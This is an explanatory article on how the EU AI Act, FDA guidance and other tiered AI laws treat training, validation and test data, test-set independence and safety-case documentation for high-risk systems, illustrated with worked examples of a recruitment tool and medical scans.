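# Safety cases and test-set documentation for high-risk AI systems

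## Risk tiers, test sets and safety cases explained

A high-risk AI system is one that a law places in a tier with requirements the developer must meet before anyone may sell or use the system. Common examples are software that screens job applicants and the AI in robots that assist surgeons. The developer has to test the system on suitable data, record the tests and justify the claim that the system is safe enough. Test-set documentation records what data the tests used and how the system performed. A safety case is a written argument that the system is safe enough.

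Both are only as good as the test they rely on. If the model was exposed to the test data during development, its score will probably be too high, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

### Why laws sort AI by risk

A spam filter and a program that examines visa applications may use much the same technique. An error by the filter causes someone to miss an email, while an error by the visa program may keep a family apart for a year. The same testing duties for both would therefore be either far too heavy for the filter or too light to be useful for the visa program.

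The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act's preamble, quoted on the Commission's *Recital 26* page, ties the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a rare but lethal failure can matter as much as a frequent nuisance. The legislators weighed the risks in advance and wrote lists of uses, so in practice nobody calculates the risk of each product.

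The top tier contains nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The ninth, which legislators added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The next tier is high-risk systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their bodies or faces). Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Medical devices and lifts are examples. For some Annex I products, such as motor vehicles, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery, little of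 the Act applies directly, and the AI requirements are to be introduced through the sector's own law.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, log system activity, arrange human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Article 10 governs the data used to train, validate and test these systems, and Annex IV lists what must go in the technical documentation, which describes the system and its tests.

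A system in an Annex III area is not always high-risk. Its provider may make the initial judgement that it poses no significant risk, but must write down that assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

Below the high-risk tier, some systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine, and deep fakes need labels. All other systems are free of requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that this last group makes up 85 per cent of AI systems, but the figure dates from the drafting of the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, and the market has changed a great deal since. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among the uses that face few rules or none.

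The risk tiers depend on what a system is used for, but a large language model has thousands of uses, so the legislators wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The most capable models form a higher tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through everything people build on the model. Their providers have to assess and reduce those risks.

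A model is presumed to fall into that tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Computation is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can count it before any testing. The two schemes can apply to the same company. If it trains such a model and then sells a recruitment tool built on it, it must follow the model rules for the model and the high-risk rules for the tool.

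### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that predicts which job applicants a recruiter would invite to interview. The company has 10,000 past applications, each with the recruiter's decision. It shuffles them and splits them into three sets.

The first 7,000 are training data. The model's parameters are numbers, often millions of them, and a training program adjusts them until the model's predictions agree with the recorded decisions as often as possible. The next 1,500 are validation data. The company builds several versions of the tool, some larger, some trained for longer, some with a stricter cut-off for "invite", and keeps whichever does best on this pile. The last 1,500 are the test set. They stay in a locked folder until the company has finished choosing, and then it runs the final version on them and writes down the share of decisions the tool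 got right. (Whether the recruiter had decided wisely is a different problem, which no split of the data can fix.)

A model should be tested on applications it was not trained on, because its score on the training data can overstate how well it will judge new applicants. In an extreme case, a program that stores all 7,000 training applications with their answers, and tosses a coin for any application it does not recognise, would score 100 per cent on the training data but only about 50 per cent on new applicants. Real models fall somewhere between this program and a good recruiter. They learn patterns that hold for applicants in general, but also coincidences in the training data, such as four out of five people who mentioned sailing happening to get an interview. Both raise the score on the training data, but only the general patterns help with new applicants.

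Partial overlap does damage too, and the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the tool's true accuracy on new cases and *f* the fraction of the test set that it has memorised. The expected score is then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

If the tool's true accuracy is 80 per cent and it has memorised 300 of the 1,500 test applications, *f* is 0.2 and the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84 per cent. The tool then appears to get 16 applicants in a hundred wrong when it really gets 20 wrong. A buyer who had set the limit at 17 would accept a tool that exceeds it.

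Validation data also become unreliable for judging the final model, though less obviously than training data. The model was never fitted to them, but people used them to choose between versions, so the winning version's lead is partly due to luck on those 1,500 applications. Measuring its performance fairly therefore requires a third set, the test set.

The Act gives each kind of data a legal definition, in points 29 to 32 of the list on the European Commission's *Article 3* page:

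- Training data are "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters".
- Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", partly so as to prevent overfitting, which is the sailing problem.
- A validation data set may be "a separate data set or part of the training data set".
- Testing data (the Act's term for the test set) are for "providing an independent evaluation of the AI system", to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

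The third definition permits the common practice of cross-validation, in which a developer short of data splits the training set into, for example, five parts, fits the model on four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for checking. The definition of testing data contains no such permission, and the word "independent" suggests that reusing training data this way is not allowed. But Article 3 does not define "independent". It could mean that the test items were absent from training, that nobody used them to tune the system, or that someone other than the developer ran the test. A provider that meets only the weakest of these readings has shown much less than one that meets all three.

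### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author has to define "acceptably safe", connect each claim to its evidence, and answer or admit the reasons for doubt. With a checklist, the recruitment company could truthfully tick "tested on held-out data" (data kept away from training and tuning) and "accuracy above 80 per cent", and the tool might still be unfit for a customer who hires warehouse staff. All 10,000 applications were for office jobs, and the checklist had no item covering that. In a safety case, the company would have to claim that results on office applicants carry over to warehouse applicants and give grounds for the claim, which a reviewer could then challenge.

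Two inspectors using the same checklist will mostly reach the same answer, and a small firm can fill one in. A safety argument takes longer to write and judge, and a fluent author can make a weak one look solid. The AI Act's technical documentation is closer to a checklist, since Annex IV is a list of contents, but the provider must also write it so that it demonstrates the system's compliance.

### Who checks

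Responsibility under the Act starts with the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that commissions a screening tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider. An employer that only uses the tool is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU member states designate for this work, currently cover only biometric systems within Annex III, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The company with the recruitment tool therefore tests its own product, writes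 its own file and signs it off.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of legal compliance. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

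Regulators mostly get involved once a system is on sale. Each member state has a market surveillance authority that polices these systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems built on such a model where one company or group made both, as well as AI in the very largest online platforms and search engines. For the systems it supervises, the Office can order access, inspect premises and require a company to keep its data. It may also appoint independent auditors. An auditor hired by the provider cannot rely on these powers and sees only what the contract allows.

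The first outsider to look at the test data for a stand-alone system outside biometrics may well be an official responding to a complaint.

### The current timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI embedded in regulated products. The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded AI. The European Union gave as its main reasons that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament's researchers report that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

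With the dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation put together, the schedule is:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then in application, including those for general-purpose models |
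| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI embedded in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a general pause. That warning is clearly right for general-purpose models, but the amendment does delay the obligations for high-risk systems, and a grace period extends the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations. The full duties apply only if the design changes significantly.

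The grace period gives a provider a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. A recruitment tool launched in November could stay on sale to private employers for years without test data that meet Article 10 or documentation that meets Annex IV. This depends largely on whether retraining the model on new job applications counts as a significant change in design, which is unclear from the wording of the grace period.

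## What tiered laws require of test data and its documentation

A company that launches a recruitment tool in the EU after 2 December 2027 will have testing duties under several provisions of the AI Act. Article 10 covers data quality, Article 15 the accuracy the company declares, Article 11 and Annex IV the technical documentation, and Article 18 how long the company must keep that documentation. None of these provisions requires providers to hold out a separate test set, although compliance guides often say the Act does. Any such duty would rest on the word "independent" in the Act's definition of testing data.

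### The quality of the data

Article 10 applies the same rules to training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to manage all three in a way that suits the system's purpose, and the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page lists eight matters to deal with. For the recruitment company's 1,500 test applications, they come to roughly this:

- the design choices behind the data set
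- where the applications came from and, since they are personal data, why somebody first collected them
- how people labelled, cleaned and updated them
- what the company assumes the data measure
- whether it has enough suitable data
- which biases could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- what it does to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- which gaps in the data stand in the way of compliance, and how to close them

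The entry on assumptions usually gets too little attention. The company's data record whom a recruiter invited to interview, and the company assumes those choices are a fair guide to who deserved one. If the recruiter was prejudiced, a tool could match 95 per cent of the decisions and be just as prejudiced. The test score would not reveal the prejudice, so the company has to write the assumption down and defend it.

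Under paragraph 3, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page omits this qualification and calls for data "free of errors". The summary is not binding, and a provider that relied on it would think a single mislabelled application put it in breach.

The last sentence of paragraph 3 is more troublesome because it allows a provider to meet these standards with either each data set or "a combination thereof". Suppose the company adds 2,000 warehouse applications to its training data and none to its test set. The combined data now represent both kinds of applicant, so on a literal reading the company has complied, but its test score would still provide no evidence about warehouse applicants. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this, but the sentence makes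 no exception for test data.

Under paragraph 4, the data must take account of the place and circumstances in which customers will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider that tests a hiring tool only on Irish job applications would struggle to justify selling it in Portugal, where CVs and qualifications look different.

Some high-risk systems involve no training, such as software that ranks an employer's job applicants using rules that experts wrote by hand. For these systems, the quality rules apply only to the testing data under paragraph 6.

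The July 2026 amendments changed little of this. They deleted paragraph 5, which let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The permission matters for testing because a company that wants to know whether its tool is less accurate for disabled applicants generally has to know which test applicants are disabled. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the company may use such data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access to the data, which, read literally, excludes an auditor the company itself has hired.

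A bigger change may follow for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where the law covering the product already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Until it does, a manufacturer of AI-based scanners cannot be sure how much of Article 10 will apply to its test data.

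### The accuracy a provider declares

Article 15, which the amendments did not change, requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any use, so the recruitment company must decide whether 80 per cent is good enough and be able to defend its decision. It must decide before testing, because Article 9, on risk management, requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

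The choice of metric can matter as much as the score. Suppose the recruiter invited only 150 of the 1,500 test applicants. A tool that rejected everybody would be useless to an employer, yet it would agree with the recruiter in 1,350 cases, or 90 per cent. A more informative report would give the share of the 150 that the tool found and the share of the tool's invitations that the recruiter also made.

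In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical rules for the AI Act. The request defines "accuracy" as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, as one possible metric among several. A provider that declares only the share of correct answers may therefore fall short of Article 15, even if it reports that share honestly.

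### What goes in the file and how long it stays there

The provider has to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the minimum contents, "as applicable" to the system in question. On testing, the file must contain:

- the validation and testing procedures, with information about the data used and "their main characteristics"
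- the metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with the Act's other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts
- a description of why the performance metrics suit this particular system
- the overall accuracy to expect, and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- test logs, and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
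- the same test records for any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the computing resources used for testing
- the arrangements for evaluating performance after the sale

Dates and signatures are some of the more useful items on the list. If a test report is dated 3 March and the training records show that the company retrained the model on 10 March, the report describes a different model from the one on sale. A signature identifies someone an investigator can question. Because the Act requires "all" test reports, a company that ran the test set twelve times and filed only the best result would have left out eleven reports, provided that each run produced one. The Act does not define a test report or a test log, so a developer who runs a quick check and writes nothing up may be able to argue that there was nothing to file.

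Accuracy for groups is often the hardest entry to fill in well. If 3 per cent of the 1,500 test applicants have a disability, the group has 45 members, and each additional error lowers the group's measured accuracy by more than two percentage points. Annex IV requires neither a minimum group size nor a margin of error.

Annex IV requires providers to describe the provenance of training data, how they obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. For testing data, it requires only the main characteristics. No entry requires providers to say whether any test items also appeared in the training data, who had access to the test set, or how often the developers used it, so they could complete every entry truthfully without disclosing that the test set had leaked.

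Article 11 may make up for some of this, because the file has to demonstrate compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it. An official could reasonably object that a file with no information on overlap does little to demonstrate compliance, but would have to think to ask about it. An explicit line in Annex IV would have required every provider to address overlap.

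The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also "small mid-caps" (companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large), supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies have to accept it. How much information about testing the form requires will matter a great deal, since many makers of recruitment software are small enough to use it.

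Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, along with the quality-management records and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system complies. It does not require the provider to keep the test data. In year six, an investigator could read a signed report that the tool was 80 per cent accurate for disabled applicants but be unable to repeat the test, because Article 4a required the company to delete the disability data years earlier. The Act also does not require the provider to keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each test file, which would at least let someone confirm later that a surviving copy matched the original.

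### Whether the Act requires a held-out set

Suppose the recruitment company does not use a locked folder. It trains the tool on all 10,000 applications, tests it on 1,500 of them and reports an accuracy of 97 per cent. Most people would call this cheating, but it is hard to name the provision the company has broken.

Article 10 does not obviously forbid overlap between the data sets. Paragraph 1 requires training, validation and testing data sets to meet the quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used". These criteria cover relevance, representativeness, errors, bias and gaps, but not overlap, and the 1,500 applications could satisfy them all.

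The case against the company therefore starts from the Act's definition of testing data, which refers to an independent evaluation that confirms expected performance. The tool may have memorised the company's 1,500 applications, so testing it on them does not confirm how it will treat new ones, and they are not testing data in the Act's sense. The Act expressly permits overlap with the training set only for validation data.

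The company can reply that a definition imposes no duty by itself. If its 1,500 applications are not testing data, then it has no testing data, and Article 10 has no test set to apply to, because its requirements cover test sets only "whenever such data sets are used". Anyone arguing against the company must also show that a provider is required to have testing data.

Other provisions supply that step, but only when read together. They mean that a provider must test its system, that it must use testing data to do so, and that the data must allow an independent evaluation. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, and Annex IV requires information about the testing data used. Article 10(6) applies the quality rules to the testing data of systems that have no training data, which would make little sense if testing data were optional. Article 15 requires a declared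 level of accuracy, which an employer who buys the tool will naturally take as a forecast for its own applicants.

This is the better reading, and a provider would be unwise to plan on any other. The EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and a declared accuracy that comes from memorised cases would defeat the purpose of declaring it. But guides that say the law expressly requires a held-out set are wrong.

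One problem is that the word "independent" describes the evaluation, not the data. A provider might pay an outside laboratory to run the tool on the training data and call the evaluation independent. That claim should fail, because the result does not show how the tool performs on new applicants, but the wording does not rule it out.

An inferred duty also lacks the details that an express rule could have stated, such as whether the test set may contain a near copy of a training item, whether the same person may appear in both the training and test sets, or how many times a developer may use the test set before it stops being independent. Providers have to answer these questions themselves, and two honest companies may reach different answers. No authority can enforce a view on them until December 2027 at the earliest, and a judgment from the Court of Justice could take years after that.

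A provider that builds on somebody else's model also cannot see whether the test data was used to train that model. The recruitment company can keep its 1,500 applications out of its own training program, but the developer of the underlying language model may already have collected some of them, for instance because applicants had posted their CVs online. Article 25 requires the supplier of a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The provider could use the agreement to ask for a search of the training data, although the Act does not list that among the things a supplier must offer.

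### The standards meant to fill the gap

The EU usually makes general legal wording more specific through a harmonised standard. The European Commission sends a request to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The national members comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again before publication. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

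Only that last step creates the presumption of compliance, and only for the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation.

This arrangement gives the people who write the standards a lot of power. In *Standardised bias?*, the legal scholars Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue that the Act hands difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They fear that the standards will be either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. They are writing about bias, and test independence is a better subject for a technical committee because people disagree about what is fair, while statisticians broadly agree on what goes wrong when test items leak into training. The committee mostly has to decide how much checking is reasonable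 to ask of a provider.

The Commission's June 2025 request covers ten areas, including data, accuracy, robustness and quality management. Its brief instruction on data asks for specifications that cover "all elements" of Article 10. None of those elements concerns separating the sets, so a committee that followed this instruction alone could leave the matter out. However, the drafters must also take full account of the definitions in Article 3, which include the word "independent". Where applicable, the standards must also contain objectively verifiable criteria and testing procedures.

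The most important standard for test data is prEN 18284, a draft European standard on the quality and governance of data sets. Its scope expressly includes test data, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, and it will define ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness. James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convened the working group, outlines a June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Clause 11 of that version covers the use of data sets in AI, "especially semantic independence of testing data".

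The outline does not define the phrase, but "semantic" suggests that the drafters had more in mind than identical records. If an applicant sends the same CV twice, the second time with a new covering letter, the two files differ but mean almost the same thing. Training a system on one and testing it on the other is a weak test. A clause covering such cases would give providers and authorities a much firmer basis than one adjective in a definition.

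The standard, prEN 18284, is not available yet. Luxembourg's standards office still listed it as under development in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026), and the clause could change or disappear before publication. In 2025 Davenport was appealing for more experts and more input, especially on the governance of data sets, which does not suggest that the text was nearly finished.

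CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary measure under which a draft AI standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the data standard takes this route, it might be published with a loophole in the clause on test independence that a reviewer had already spotted, and the loophole would be fixed only later.

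The only finished standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it at the end of July as the first standard supporting the Act. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

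CEN-CENELEC's public draft *prEN 18286* (2025) requires providers to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, though the final text may differ. The plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results, and must set out the test conditions so that somebody else can reproduce the test. Providers must also keep written evidence of the outcome. The draft recommends linking each version of the system to its data sets, which would help an investigator identify which test set a signed report refers to.

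The word "validation" can be ambiguous in such files. In the draft, it means confirming with evidence that a system meets requirements suited to its purpose, and a note explains that this has no direct connection with the validation data of machine learning. A "validation report" may therefore describe a final acceptance test or the data on which engineers tuned the model, and only the final test provides much evidence of how the system will perform on new applicants.

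The draft of EN 18286 includes a table showing which parts of the Act it covers. The table lists the first sentence of Article 11(1), most of Article 17 on quality management, and Article 72 on monitoring after the sale, but not Article 10 or Article 15. For data sets, the draft refers providers to prEN 18284. If the final version has the same table, following EN 18286 in full would give a company a presumption of conformity for its procedures but not for its test set.

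Accuracy is in a similar position. The October 2025 draft referred to prEN 18229-2, a separate text on accuracy and robustness, for methods of testing accuracy. By July 2026, Portail Qualité used that number for a text on transparency, and its list of major projects included evaluation methods for computer vision but no general standard on accuracy.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. The Commission already replaced a 2023 request with this one in 2025, and it can presumably renew the work again. If prEN 18284 is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to justify their test sets from the wording of the Act.

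### Spain's interim guidance

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published practical guides for companies that do not want to wait. The data guide (AESIA, 2025), dated 10 December, came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the amendments to the Act had passed.

Its most useful warning on test data is that a system whose data all comes from one place may do well in tests on data from that place and perform very differently on data from anywhere else. Keeping the test set separate from the training data doesn't prevent this. The recruitment company's 1,500 test applications may share no record with its training data, but they all went through the same recruiter at the same firm. A customer with different recruiters could see much lower accuracy. To find out, the company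 would need test applications from a second employer, which are harder to obtain than a random split of its own files but would be considerably more informative.

AESIA also gives more detail about records than the Act does. Its template for a data-quality report includes when each check ran, who was responsible for running, evaluating and reviewing it, and where the company stores the report. In one worked example, the company checks the staff records used for a promotion tool for logical errors, such as a leaving date that falls before the joining date. Such checks apply to test data as much as to training data, because a wrong record in the test set also makes the score wrong.

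Article 10 is mainly addressed to providers, but AESIA's guide advises deployers responsible for training or test data to apply the same measures. This would include an employer that supplies its own past applications for a trial of the tool.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The act has a tier for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care. Operators of these systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. They must also be ready to explain, as far as technically possible, how the system reached a result, and to give an overview of the training data.

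The Korean Act has no counterpart to the EU's definition of testing data or to Annex IV's list of test records. An operator would find it hard to show that a system was reliable without testing it, but the Act leaves the method to the operator and to government guidance. It is therefore even less clear than in the EU whether test data must be separate from training data, since the EU definition at least contains a word that bears on the question.

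Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI came closer to addressing tests, but the state later changed course. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Developers would have had to tell their business customers how they had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before offering it, and how they had governed its training data. The law had no rule on held-out data, but customers could have asked specific questions about the evaluation.

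That law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notifying people when software has influenced a decision about them and giving them a way to challenge the result. Developers must still give their customers documentation, including the categories of training data and the system's known limitations. A developer cannot honestly describe those limitations without some testing, but the law largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

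## When a test set counts as independent

The recruitment company runs its tool on 1,500 old applications to forecast how the tool will treat future ones. The test score is a fair forecast if the test applications resemble the training data about as closely as the future applications will. If they resemble it more closely, the score will probably be too high. A test set can resemble the training data in several ways, so it can be independent in one respect and not in another.

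### Degrees of independence

At a minimum, no record can appear in both the training data and the test set. A program can check this in seconds by comparing files, but it will miss an applicant who applied twice with different covering letters. A random split may put one of her applications in the training data and the other in the test set, so that the tool is tested on someone whose career, and probably whose result, it was trained on.

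The company can prevent this by keeping all of a person's applications in the same set. But both sets would still come from the same source, so only applications from a second employer would show that the tool had picked up one recruiter's habits, such as favouring graduates of one university.

Suppose the company obtains a second employer's records from the same years as its own. If both employers froze hiring in spring 2020, they turned down nearly everybody who applied then. A tool could learn that a covering letter about lockdown means rejection, and the same pattern would appear in the second employer's records. Applications from after the training period would show that the pattern no longer holds.

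Even applications submitted later, by new people to a new employer, can contain paraphrases of the training data. Many applicants adapt the same covering letters from the same websites, and a tool that has learned how a recruiter treats one version has an advantage when tested on the others. The draft European standard's phrase "semantic independence" seems to refer to this kind of overlap.

Whether a test set is independent enough depends on what the developer claims about the system, so zero overlap is not always the right target. If a third of future applicants will use those same covering letters, a test set without them would be harder than real life. A clinic that builds a tool to monitor its existing patients can reasonably test it on later visits by those patients, since the tool will be used on them. If the clinic wants to sell the tool to other clinics, it needs to test it on other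 patients.

Separating data in one way does not guarantee that it is separated in another. Data from two sites can still include the same patients, because a patient may have had one scan at a local clinic and the next at a university hospital.

### The FDA's definition

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices can be sold, has been more explicit about independence than the EU's legislators. It defines test data in its guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to modify an AI device, for example by retraining it, and how it will test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

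*FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), a client alert from the law firm King & Spalding, quotes the definition of test data from the FDA's December 2024 guidance. Test data are data that the manufacturer keeps from the algorithm until training is over and then uses to gauge how well the model works. They should typically represent the patients and settings the device is for. They should be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from several sites that supplied neither. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

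The FDA's definition is much clearer than the AI Act. A developer that chose its cut-off score on the test data would plainly not meet it, whereas under the AI Act somebody would have to argue the point from the word "independent". But the FDA's definition has less legal force, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law.

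The FDA gives more detail in a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It explains that reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, "sampled from completely different clinical sites" being its example, and whether they are "sequestered from the model developers". Sequestration concerns who could see the data, which a comparison of the files cannot reveal. For training and test data alike, the draft recommends that a manufacturer report, among other things:

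- the clinical sites, each identified in the same way throughout the application
- the period in which the sites collected the data
- the size and limitations of each data set
- how it split the development data, and what it used each part for
- the controls that kept the test data away from development
- why the test amounts to "a robust external validation"
- how it stored the data and kept track of versions

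A reviewer can use the site names in the application to check whether a site, such as "Site 3", supplied both training and test data, without seeing the scans. The collection dates similarly show whether the two sets overlap in time. However, the FDA does not recommend any particular time gap, and its passage on independence does not mention items that repeat each other in different words.

The draft also covers the reference standard, meaning the best available account of what was wrong with each patient. If clinicians supplied it, the manufacturer should say how many there were, what qualifications and information they had, and how far they disagreed. The choice of clinicians also affects independence. If the same two radiologists labelled the training and test scans, and both tend to miss small fractures, a model that has learned to miss them will be marked correct.

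Manufacturers that sell in both the EU and the US need to be careful with the word "validation", because the AI Act and the FDA's draft define it differently. The AI Act uses "validation data" to mean the data for tuning a model, whereas the FDA's draft calls those "tuning" data and uses "validation" to mean the final check of performance. An accuracy of 94 per cent "on the validation data" may therefore be a result on tuning data in a European file and a final test result in an American one.

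The draft had not been finalized as of October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put its completion on the B-list, the second tier of priorities. The agency has now made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The fourth is that training data sets are independent of test sets. Under it, developers should consider all potential sources of dependence, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired. This covers patients more directly than the 2024 definition, which mentions only sites.

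### Device classes

The FDA's counterpart to the EU's risk tiers has three classes: Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate and Class III for high. Devices in all classes are subject to general controls, such as registration and injury reporting, unless the FDA has exempted them. Certain Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which for a device built on generative AI could include monitoring after the sale (FDA, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, 2024).

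The class also affects the route to market. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A typical Class II device goes through the 510(k) procedure, where the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If there is no such device, and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route.

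The recommendations on test data apply to all three routes. The FDA intends to tailor its testing expectations to a device's risk, so a Class III manufacturer will probably need more evidence, but the draft doesn't set a lower standard of independence for Class II. That seems right, because leakage misleads a reviewer about a moderate-risk device just as it does about a high-risk one, although the consequences may be less severe.

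### Two scans of one patient

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chest scans, two from each of 5,000 patients. It shuffles the scans and puts 7,000 in the training data, 1,500 in the validation data and 1,500 in the test set. For each test scan, the chance that the same patient's other scan is in the training data is 7,000 in 9,999, or about 70 per cent. Around 1,050 of the 1,500 test scans therefore come from patients who also appear in the training data. With four scans per patient, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data rises to about 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent.

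How much this matters depends on whether the model can recognise people. If it recognises one in five of those 1,050 people, from an old fracture or a pacemaker, and repeats the diagnosis it learned, it gets 210 scans, or 14 per cent of the test set, right from memory, assuming the diagnoses have not changed. If its true accuracy is 80 per cent, its expected score is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.8, or about 83 per cent.

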